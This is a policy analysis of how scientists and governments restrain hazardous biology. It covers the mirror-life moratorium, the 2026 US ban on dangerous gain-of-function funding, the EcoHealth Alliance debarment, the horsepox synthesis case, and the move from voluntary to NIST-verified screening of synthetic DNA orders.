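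*Science* printed a warning about mirror life as early as 1992. The letter, which Smith (2025) quoted in *Opening remarks* to a National Academies workshop, predicted that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and urged its would-be makers to think the matter through first. Few did, and as late as 2019 a scientific workshop favoured funding mirror bacteria, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (2026). Specialists had the relevant knowledge for three decades before a group worked out the consequences in detail.

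The response was quick. In February 2025, at a meeting at Asilomar fifty years after the first, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would pose no severe risk. Several American funders have said they will not support work aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The main British public funder has only listed mirror biology among the topics with a risk of misuse. In March 2026 *Mirror Life*, a brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and asked for a worldwide precautionary moratorium. In July the U.S. Government used a footnote to include the creation of mirror organisms in the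 research that federal agencies may not fund.

The latest position comes from academics at the National University of Singapore, which co-hosted a meeting on mirror life on 28 and 29 September 2026. In their Straits Times article, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they note that no binding global ban exists and that many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded work. Scientists still disagree about how early in the work toward a mirror bacterium a ban should start.

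That last disagreement is difficult because the early steps are also the useful ones. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid. The J. Craig Venter Institute, whose scientists built the first synthetic bacterial cell, wants a halt to efforts to create mirror life, but its *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that work on mirror molecules continue. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes such molecules, says that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that a broad moratorium on early-stage research would be premature. His *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025) calls for an effort to bridge the divergent views. The Singapore academics suggest monitoring the work more closely as laboratories combine the capabilities that a mirror organism would need. That seems better than setting a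 single limit early, though it would require someone to do the monitoring.

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, rejects the premise. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he said that a mirror bacterium would be at a gross disadvantage in competition and would not survive well. He compared the alarm to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. He may be right about survival, and no experiment can fully settle that without making the organism. His comparison is weaker, because a ban on transistors would have given up computers, whereas both sides here want to keep the mirror molecules, and few people can name a benefit that needs a living mirror bacterium. If the benefit is that small, even a modest chance of an irreversible disaster is a good reason to stop.

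It is uncertain whether everyone has stopped, and no organisation keeps a register that would settle the question. An article in Think Global Health said that, as far as its writers' team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had halted. A year later, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) said that some laboratories "have articulated the goal" of building a mirror cell, and that some scientists may pursue one despite the warnings. Both statements could be true if those laboratories have since dropped the goal.

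The people reporting the consensus are largely the people who built it. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that works with the people who wrote the warning, requested the workshop behind the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Matthew Nicotra signed the 2024 article and is one of Kalra's co-authors. Such overlap is normal in a small field and does not make the warning wrong, but it means that several endorsements are less independent than they look.

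The renunciation has required little sacrifice so far, since no one could have built a mirror bacterium in these two years anyway. But it has made an ambition that funders once supported hard for a young scientist to defend. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass, another signatory, as saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this, and adds that prevention is proving harder than one might expect. The renunciation won't be properly tested until a laboratory is close to succeeding and has a rival.

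### How far voluntary rules can go

Guidelines have been as quick as their defenders claim. The flu researchers needed a month to announce their pause. The second Asilomar statement came about two months after the mirror-life warning. The US funding ban came nineteen months after the warning, and agencies then had another 180 days to write their instructions. Scientists can also agree on guidelines across borders without a treaty. Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University, who helped develop the Tianjin guidelines, signed the mirror-life warning with colleagues from Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere. Kalra and colleagues consider this sort of contact essential and advise the United States to work with Chinese scientists early, because an approach limited to allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

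Voluntary guidelines bind only those who choose to follow them. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to use the technique to make babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had made gene-edited babies. Colleagues condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. If he had been working on a contagious organism, condemnation afterwards would have been of little use.

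Defenders of voluntary restraint can reply that scientists who reject it often need help from those who accept it. A mirror bacterium would take large investment and rare skills, so a scientist who wanted to make one would have to find money, staff and suppliers in a field that had turned against the idea. Gene-editing an embryo takes only a small team and a clinic. Voluntary restraint should therefore work better against projects that are expensive and need many specialists, and become less effective as costs fall. The warning about mirror bacteria evidently wasn't a call to depend on restraint for long. A two-author article in Think Global Health said outright that scientific self-restraint is "not enough" and asked for durable policy.

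The other standard complaint is that guidelines let scientists judge their own work. The flu pause supports this complaint, since the signatories wanted to resume their experiments and eventually decided that they could. In the mirror-life warning, however, scientists argued against their own projects. One practical defence of self-judgement is that few outsiders can follow the technical questions, but the history of recombinant DNA suggests that they can learn. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, unhappy that Harvard scientists were in effect approving their own experiments, halted the riskier work and appointed a board of local citizens to study it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with a few extra precautions, which was close to what the scientists had wanted. The council then made those rules law for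 every laboratory in the city, including those that took no federal money.

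## Conditions attached to research funding

Cambridge needed its own law because the NIH Guidelines applied only to institutions that took NIH money. Those institutions had to follow the Guidelines even though Congress had never voted on them.

A university accepts the terms of a research grant when it draws the money. If it breaks them, the agency can demand a correction, refuse to pay for part of the work, or suspend or end the grant. In serious cases, the government can debar an institution or a person from federal grants and contracts for a period of years. The institution can contest the decision, but it must keep paying salaries in the meantime.

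Funding terms can apply to work that the agency doesn't pay for. The NIH Guidelines cover all work with recombinant or synthetic DNA at any institution that receives NIH support for such work, so they still apply to a risky experiment that a university funds from a private gift. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, institutions must report significant accidents and violations within 30 days, and potential exposures in high-containment laboratories immediately. Since June 2025 they have also had to post the minutes of their biosafety committees online. NIH (2026) has proposed extending the rules to toxins and to natural pathogens that cause human disease. Each institution would also sign an assurance of compliance, valid for four years. Comments on the draft closed on 19 October 2026.

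### From the 2012 policy to Executive Order 14292

The NIH Guidelines dealt with accidents, and the terms of US grants did not address misuse until 2012, during the argument over the H5N1 ferret experiments, which NIH had funded. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the political use of "gain of function" to the same argument. In biology, the phrase covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, including harmless changes.

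The 2012 policy required federal agencies to look for DURC in the research they funded. A 2014 policy gave universities the same task and required them to set up review committees. Under guidance issued in 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, had to review proposals before NIH could fund work on enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic. This review allowed NIH to lift the funding pause of October 2014. NIH sent only a handful of projects to the HHS committee, and HHS did not name the committee's members. As late as January 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, urged HHS in *High Risk Research* to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces risk.

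In May 2024 the White House combined these policies into one, with a longer list of agents. The new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). On 5 May President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but OSTP took more than fourteen months.

In the meantime, it was unclear which rules applied. NIH had issued instructions for the 2024 policy in January 2025 but withdrew them two days after the order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, NIH also stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research that day. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH had decided in June to end its support for such work in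 countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and to suspend it everywhere else. Both measures covered collaborations involving no NIH money. USDA, the US agriculture department, gave organisations until 27 June to return a spreadsheet of their gain-of-function projects.

The government halted a whole category of federally funded research in about six weeks, without a vote in Congress. Laboratories then spent more than a year under the suspension, although no one had written its final terms.

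### What the 2026 policy bans

The replacement, the U.S. Government policy dated 20 July 2026, sorts federally funded life-science research into four restricted categories.

| Category | Test | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | It seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and could do significant harm to society | Prohibited |
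| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | It could potentially lead to one of those outcomes, and could do significant harm to society | Possible after independent review |
| Research involving countries or entities of concern | Any life-science research in a listed country, or by a listed institution or person outside the United States | Prohibited |
| Other risky international research | It could reasonably threaten health, safety, the economy or national security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Possible after a risk assessment |

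The seven outcomes are the Fink headings as revised in 2012: a more harmful agent, weaker immunity or vaccines, resistance to treatment or detection, easier spread, a changed host range, a more susceptible host, and the return of an extinct agent. The 2012 policy applied them only to its 15 named agents and toxins. The new policy applies them to any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing. In *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, Cobb (2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach centred on consequences.

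Such a wide definition alone would cover much of ordinary microbiology. Laboratories often adapt human viruses to mice to test vaccines, for example, which changes the viruses' host range. The second half of the test, significant harm to society, has to separate that work from dangerous research. The policy's examples of harm include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. Harm can also come from an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread.

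The line between prohibited and potential research depends mainly on likelihood. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. At some higher, undefined likelihood, the risk becomes "substantial" and the ban applies. But likelihood doesn't matter when one of the seven outcomes is the purpose of the experiment. If a team sets out to change a virus's host range, which is a listed outcome, whether the ban applies depends only on the judgement about harm to society.

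The policy is not entirely consistent about whether potential dangerous gain-of-function research may be funded after a successful review. According to the table in its text, such research may receive money after review. But according to its definitions, the risk mitigation plan that every such project needs is not a plan for allowing the research. The most sensible reading is that researchers must change the experiment until the danger is gone, and that the review body checks whether they have. Agencies could settle this with a sentence in their guidance.

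### From the researcher to the review body

The lead researcher first judges whether the project might fall into either gain-of-function category, and must attest to that judgement in writing before applying for funding. If it might, the researcher and a university committee prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. A designated university official then certifies that the application is accurate.

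The funding agency checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that nobody has flagged. If it is considering funding a project that may involve dangerous gain-of-function research, it asks for a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, and sends them to a single government-wide review body. That body should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, and the agency then makes the final decision. A faster review, limited to 30 days, is available for declared health or agricultural emergencies and for work critical to national security.

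The funding agencies set up what the policy calls an "independent third-party review body", and officials sit on it alongside outside specialists. It is independent of the researcher and the university, but less clearly independent of the government that pays for the work. It will have to publish its members' names and an annual report on its recommendations, so outsiders will be able to see more of it than they could of the HHS committee.

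After the grant begins, the university committee checks the mitigation plan at least once a year. If a project starts to look like dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours. This rule would have applied to a team like the Australian mouse-virus group, whose result was unexpected.

Most attestations will presumably say that a project raises no concern. The review body may check up to 25 per cent of these at random each year. Even if it checked that many, a false attestation would have a three-in-four chance of escaping the random check that year, and one that was checked might still convince the auditors.

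### Foreign partners and computer models

The foreign restrictions depend partly on location rather than hazard. Federal money may not pay for any life-science research in a country of concern, even a study of wheat roots. The same ban applies to listed institutions and individuals working anywhere outside the United States. For risky work in other countries, the agency must determine that the laboratory meets US biosafety and biosecurity standards.

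Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, remains eligible for federal money unless it involves an entity of concern. The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify such an agent in a laboratory. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene an interagency group to monitor the combination of AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

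There are practical reasons to restrict building a design but not creating it on a computer. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and the same methods produce medicines. But information can be a hazard even under the policy's own terms. A funding condition can stop grant recipients from building what they have designed, but a published design may also be useful to people the condition doesn't bind, including readers in other countries.

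### The penalties and the False Claims Act

A researcher or institution that breaks the policy may immediately lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies may treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. A laboratory that depends on grants could lose its staff, its animals and most of its projects in that time. The penalty may be too severe to be a credible threat against a large university, since it would stop hundreds of harmless studies and the agency would have to explain why.

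The policy also exposes institutions to liability under the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money or makes a false statement that is material to such a claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not honest mistakes. A defendant found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered.

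If a university falsely attests that a project is harmless and receives $2 million for it, a court may count the entire grant as the government's loss, as courts sometimes have. The damages would then be 3 × $2 million = $6 million, and a technician who reported the lie could receive between $900,000 and $1.8 million. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle claims that it had used falsified data to win and keep federal grants, and the former employee who brought the case received more than $33 million.

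A false statement creates liability under the False Claims Act only if it is material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. The 2026 policy therefore directs agencies to make every recipient confirm that compliance is material to payment. That confirmation would help the government in court but may not be decisive, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that labelling a term a condition of payment does not automatically make it material. The Court also ruled in 2000 that whistleblowers cannot use the Act to sue a state. Lower courts have applied that ruling to many state universities, which do a large share of American biology research.

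The Act makes detection more likely because it gives colleagues a reason to speak up, and they often know more than an auditor would. It does nothing about a researcher who sincerely misjudges an experiment. The policy can still penalise that person, because it lists failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated dangerous gain-of-function research as grounds for losing funds. It does not guarantee leniency for late but voluntary reports, so a researcher who realises in March that a result from January should have stopped the project has some reason to stay silent. Agencies could reduce that risk by protecting researchers who report in good faith.

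### EcoHealth Alliance

The best-known case of funding penalties in this field predates the policy. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied viruses in wildlife, received an NIH grant in 2014 to investigate coronaviruses in bats. It passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH added a condition requiring EcoHealth to stop work and notify NIH immediately if an altered virus grew much better than the virus it came from.

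NIH later concluded that one experiment had met that condition and that EcoHealth had not reported it immediately. EcoHealth disagreed, saying it had given NIH the data in a routine report in 2018. EcoHealth also submitted its next annual report almost two years late, in August 2021, and could not supply the Wuhan laboratory notebooks NIH requested. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024. In January 2025 HHS debarred the organisation and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, having already debarred the Wuhan institute for ten years.

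The organisation depended heavily on federal money, and it lost its main source of income because it had failed to report and to supervise a partner. HHS did not have to prove a crime or show that the research had hurt anyone. NIH has said that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

The case is less impressive as an example of detection. The annual report was due in September 2019, but NIH did not follow up until the pandemic had made the Wuhan laboratory a political issue. HHS's inspector general found in 2023 that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively or acted in time. The debarment came more than five years after the missed deadline. Few grants get as much attention from Congress and the press, and a similar lapse in an obscure project might have gone unnoticed. NIH also could not enter the Wuhan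 laboratory, so it could only press EcoHealth for records that the Wuhan institute was unwilling to hand over.

A larger institution might also have fared differently. EcoHealth was small, and by 2024 it had few defenders in either party. A university with a hospital, thousands of students and the support of its state's congressional delegation would be harder to exclude from federal funding.

### What agencies have issued so far

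At least one agency, NIH, appears to be late in putting the 2026 policy into practice. The review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. The policy gives two deadlines for agencies' guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in a later one. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which ended on 17 November. A week later, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to keep monitoring for agency guidance. The list did include NIH instructions of 13 November on a separate policy about buying synthetic DNA. One university's list cannot prove that no agency has acted, but Harvard would probably notice guidance from NIH, its largest biomedical funder.

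The old suspension stays in force until the new system is running, so any delay prolongs it. NIH told researchers in July that projects it had flagged as potential dangerous gain-of-function research would remain on hold until it set its own requirements. By late November, some projects had been waiting for about seventeen months. Some of them may well qualify for funding under the new policy, but nobody can yet send them through the review.

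Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees, appoint the responsible official and start annual training. The law firm Butler Snow, in its summary *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, advised them to begin before the guidance arrived. That is prudent, though a committee that starts without guidance must decide for itself what "substantial" means.

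### The virologists' objections

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, objected that the policy defines its categories broadly and that shutting down so much research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, welcomed the effort to hold foreign laboratories to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home instead of prohibiting work. Infectious disease experts made a similar complaint in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

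The dispute over preparedness depends on whether researchers can learn anything from these experiments that they cannot learn from safer ones. Supporters of the H5N1 work argued that it would show surveillance teams which changes to look for in wild viruses. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, replied that the same change can have different effects in different strains, and that researchers could learn much of what they needed by safer methods. GAO found that research of this kind has advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people, spread and cause disease. That knowledge is a real benefit, but the two sides do not agree on any example of an outbreak that such an experiment prevented or caused.

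Estimates of the danger also differ widely. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on virulent, transmissible flu in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. At the upper figure, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of starting one. Fouchier, who ran the Rotterdam experiments, replied that with his laboratory's precautions, an infection that spread to others would be expected less than once in 33 billion years. His figure assumes that the safeguards work almost perfectly and independently of one another, which is hard to believe of any workplace. Lipsitch and Inglesby, however, relied on accident records from laboratories that may have been less careful than his. Even if the true risk is well below their range, the possible death toll is so large that an experiment needs an unusually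 clear benefit to justify it.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) presented the ban as a way to stop work that could endanger American lives while other research continued. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. It allows review of borderline projects and excludes highly unlikely dangers. Defenders can add that a short list of agents, the obvious way to make the rule clearer, would miss dangerous experiments on anything not listed.

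These replies are more persuasive on preparedness than on vagueness. A researcher can look up whether a virus is on a list, but two competent committees may disagree about what counts as a "substantial risk" or "significant" harm. The penalties give universities a reason to be cautious even when the science is harmless, and a young researcher may choose another subject. The review body could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its reasoning, without hazardous information, in enough detail to serve as precedent. The policy requires a public report on the body's recommendations but does not specify how much explanation the report must contain.

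### Horsepox and private money

In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta in Canada published a paper describing how it had recreated horsepox, a virus that may no longer exist in nature, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is not known to seriously endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Critics feared that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The lead scientist, David Evans, said the work could lead to a safer smallpox vaccine and that governments needed to know such a synthesis was possible. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the project, which reportedly cost about $100,000.

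The US rules of the time did not cover the synthesis of horsepox virus because the laboratory was in Canada, the funding was private, and horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents.

The 2026 policy would solve only the problem of the list. Its seven outcomes include recreating an extinct agent, and its definition of harm includes dangerous information. If a scientist sought a federal grant for the same project today, the university would have to flag it, and the review body might well conclude that the ban applied. That conclusion could be disputed, because samples of horsepox survive in storage and the project's purpose was a vaccine.

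How the policy applies to privately funded research depends on where the work takes place. An American university that receives any federal life-science funding must identify all research on its campus that the policy covers, whoever pays for it, and report it to its main federal funder every year. The policy strongly encourages the university to stop privately funded work of the prohibited kind but does not explicitly order it to. A company with no federal funding has no duty under the policy. The government only warns that ignoring its advice may affect future eligibility for grants and contracts. This warning might influence a firm developing a smallpox vaccine, because governments are almost the only buyers, but a firm with other customers could ignore it.

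According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States will take further legislation. Executive Order 14292 also calls for a strategy on work without federal funding, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training. GAO describes three bills from early 2025. One would deny federal research grants to academic and research institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function experiments, and the other two would create an independent board to approve federal funding for high-risk research. All three depend on federal funding, so they would not constrain a private company in the United States or Canada that operates without it.

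The Alberta team could manage without a US grant, but it still needed a supplier for its DNA. It bought the DNA from a commercial manufacturer, which had to decide whether to fill the order.

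## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Synthesis screening means examining an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customer who placed it, before making or shipping the material. Few safeguards in biology have moved so far from voluntary towards binding. Competing companies agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and the US government made screening a condition of its grants in 2024. As of November 2026, laboratories with federal life-science grants must buy from suppliers that screen, but US federal law still doesn't require suppliers to screen. Bills in Congress would require it of every supplier in the American market.

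### What a supplier does with an order

Buying a gene online is easy. The customer sends a company a text file with the gene's sequence, written in the four letters that stand for nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. A typical gene is about a thousand letters long. The company makes the molecule and posts it in a small tube.

A careful supplier first uses software to compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* likens this to a security check, and most customers pass it without trouble. If nothing matches, the order goes into production.

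The software searches orders for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the harmfulness of a pathogen or toxin. Vaccine developers and makers of diagnostic tests have good reasons to order such material, so a match does not mean that the customer is planning an attack. Dangerous organisms also share many genes with harmless relatives, so the software flags some sequences that could not hurt anyone. Under the 2024 US rules, a company could exempt a sequence that technically qualified but posed no known risk, according to guidance for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

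The supplier also checks the customer. It confirms that the person and the institution exist, that the institution plausibly does this kind of work, and that neither is on a government list of barred buyers. If the software has flagged the sequence, a trained biologist takes over and asks the customer what it is for. The supplier then fills or refuses the order and reports any serious suspicion to the authorities, usually the FBI in the United States. It keeps a record so that investigators can later find out who bought what.

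False alarms far outnumber real threats. In an invented example, a company receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from somebody who means harm. The software flags that order and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, so staff have about 1,000 orders to investigate, all but one of them innocent. Halving the false alarms would save about 500 investigations, but only one in about 500 flagged orders would be a real threat. A reviewer could work for years without meeting a malicious customer and may start to accept the first plausible explanation, so the check on the customer matters as much as the software.

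The accuracy of screening software is difficult to assess because biological risks are so varied and their definitions so ambiguous, according to *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. Two tools may give different results for a sequence because one of them is wrong, or because nobody has decided whether that sequence is dangerous. The paper describes a prototype set of test sequences that a working group of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry body, built to provide a baseline for comparing tools. Four developers of screening tools ran sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. Tests have also found real gaps, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies shipped fixes for one flaw before researchers published it in October 2025.

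### The industry acts first

In 2002 American scientists announced that they had made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) begin *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* with that announcement and describe what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. In the mid-2000s private developers wrote screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* ordered part of the smallpox genome by mail. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* says this purchase made the risk of an unregulated industry evident, but notes that obtaining components is only one step in a difficult task.

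In November 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a common protocol. Members promised to screen the full sequence of every gene order, check every customer, keep records for eight years and refuse orders they could not justify. A mostly European group of firms published its own code in the same month. The consortium has since said that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. If that is right, about a fifth of capacity still belongs to companies outside the consortium, many of which may be small. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. Counting suppliers rather than capacity makes the target harder to reach but more relevant,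 because a buyer trying to avoid screening needs only one supplier that does not screen.

Soon afterward, on 27 November 2009, the US health department, HHS, published draft guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). It gave the public 60 days to comment and received 22 responses, according to the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). The guidance recommended much the same checks as the consortium's protocol, and companies were not legally required to follow it.

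A 2010 article in *Issues in Science and Technology* had recommended roughly this arrangement, with voluntary standards for the industry and government policies to encourage good behaviour. The voluntary standards lasted, but for more than a decade the government did little to reward companies that followed them.

By 2023, laboratories could make their own DNA on benchtop synthesizers, and companies were reselling material that others had made. HHS's revised guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), therefore addressed customers, resellers and machine makers as well as suppliers, though it was still voluntary. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, HHS's preparedness office, everyone who passes on a sequence of concern should verify the recipient and keep a record. Makers of benchtop machines should identify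 such sequences before the machine produces them.

### The 2024 framework

In April 2024 the White House used the government's power as a customer to promote screening, through OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which carried out an executive order on AI by President Biden. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* summarises the central rule, which is that anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from companies that follow the framework. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, had argued for such a rule in an interview with KBIA, a public radio station in Missouri. She thought it would turn screening from a burden into a commercial advantage.

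Agencies then wrote the rule into their grants. The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), for instance, told grant officers how to apply it. Rutgers University told its researchers that suppliers had to screen orders and customers, report suspicious purchases, keep records for at least three years, protect their data and publish a statement that they complied.

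The framework set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides, with a reduction to 50 scheduled for 13 October 2026. A lower threshold means more orders are screened, but it also causes more false alarms because a shorter stretch of DNA is more likely to also occur in a harmless organism.

The framework's main weakness was that suppliers vouched for themselves. In a typical statement, Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, the DNA company declares in a few sentences that it "self-attests" to complying and will update the statement if anything changes. A customer could show an auditor the declaration, but neither would know from it how well the supplier screened. Companies could also choose their own screening software, and the government had no programme for testing all of it.

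The purchasing rule took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later Executive Order 14292 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. Accounts differ on what applied in the meantime. ChinaTalk says the administration "nixed" the framework, but NIH kept the 2024 terms in its grants, and in early October 2026 the lawyer Ashwin Ram still treated the framework as binding. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) pointed out that suppliers would soon have to judge sequences by what they do, not just by their resemblance to something on a government list, but that the promised guidance on this change had not appeared.

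A supplier deciding in 2025 whether to buy better screening software had to guess what the replacement framework would require. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken the incentive to invest, and asked Congress to put the screening rule into law.

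### NSTM-6

The replacement, the 2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026. Officials call it NSTM-6. The most detailed account so far is *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit.

NSTM-6 binds the same people as the 2024 framework, namely recipients of federal life-science money and anyone they pass it on to. They must buy from certified companies, which the policy calls "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

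- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also test screening tools and suppliers by trying to get past them. Screening companies will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they can't resolve.

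Under the policy, a benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised, and it may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. This extends screening to DNA that users make themselves instead of ordering from a supplier, but only on new machines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article relaying reporting by *Science*, quotes Gronvall, who is concerned about the many machines already in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs.

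The penalties match those in the July policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, including exclusion from funding for up to five years and liability under the False Claims Act. The purchasing rule should be easier to enforce than the research ban. To check whether a laboratory bought its DNA from a certified supplier, an auditor needs only the invoices and the list of certified suppliers on the date of purchase, while judging whether an experiment carried a "substantial risk" requires a panel of virologists.

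These penalties fall on buyers. A supplier that screens orders poorly risks losing its certificate and, as a result, every customer with a federal grant. That loss would be severe for a company that sells mainly to American universities, but minor for one that sells mainly to private firms or abroad.

Federally funded laboratories already had to buy from suppliers that claimed to screen orders. Under the policy, NIST will now test that claim. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called this move to verification real progress. 王 slightly overstates the change by describing the policy as turning a voluntary practice into a mandatory one.

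| Step | Who must act | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol, 2009 | Member companies, by agreement | Mostly the companies themselves | Standing in the industry |
| US guidance, 2010 and 2023 | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| Federal framework, 2024 | Buyers with federal life-science money | Suppliers, by vouching for themselves | Action under the terms of the grant |
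| NSTM-6, 2026 | The same buyers | NIST, by testing tools and suppliers | Federal funding, for up to five years |
| Bills in Congress | Suppliers, whoever the buyer is | Federal agencies | Whatever the final law provides |

NSTM-6 comes into force in stages over 340 days. NIH issued its instructions eight days after the policy. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH's grant recipients have until 13 July 2027 to start buying DNA and RNA from Adherent Suppliers, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for benchtop machines. The older NIH terms apply until then.

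The timetable depends on NIST, because laboratories need certified suppliers, suppliers need verified screening tools, and toolmakers need NIST's standards. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy says it has a lot to do in a short time without any certainty of the money. If NIST is late, agencies will have to postpone the deadline or accept suppliers that nobody has tested, which would be effectively the same as the 2024 arrangement.

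### Why suppliers want a law

Makers of synthetic DNA ask for regulation, which companies rarely do. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs one of these companies, describes the existing screening system as largely an honour system. He explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips it avoids the expense and may win the order.

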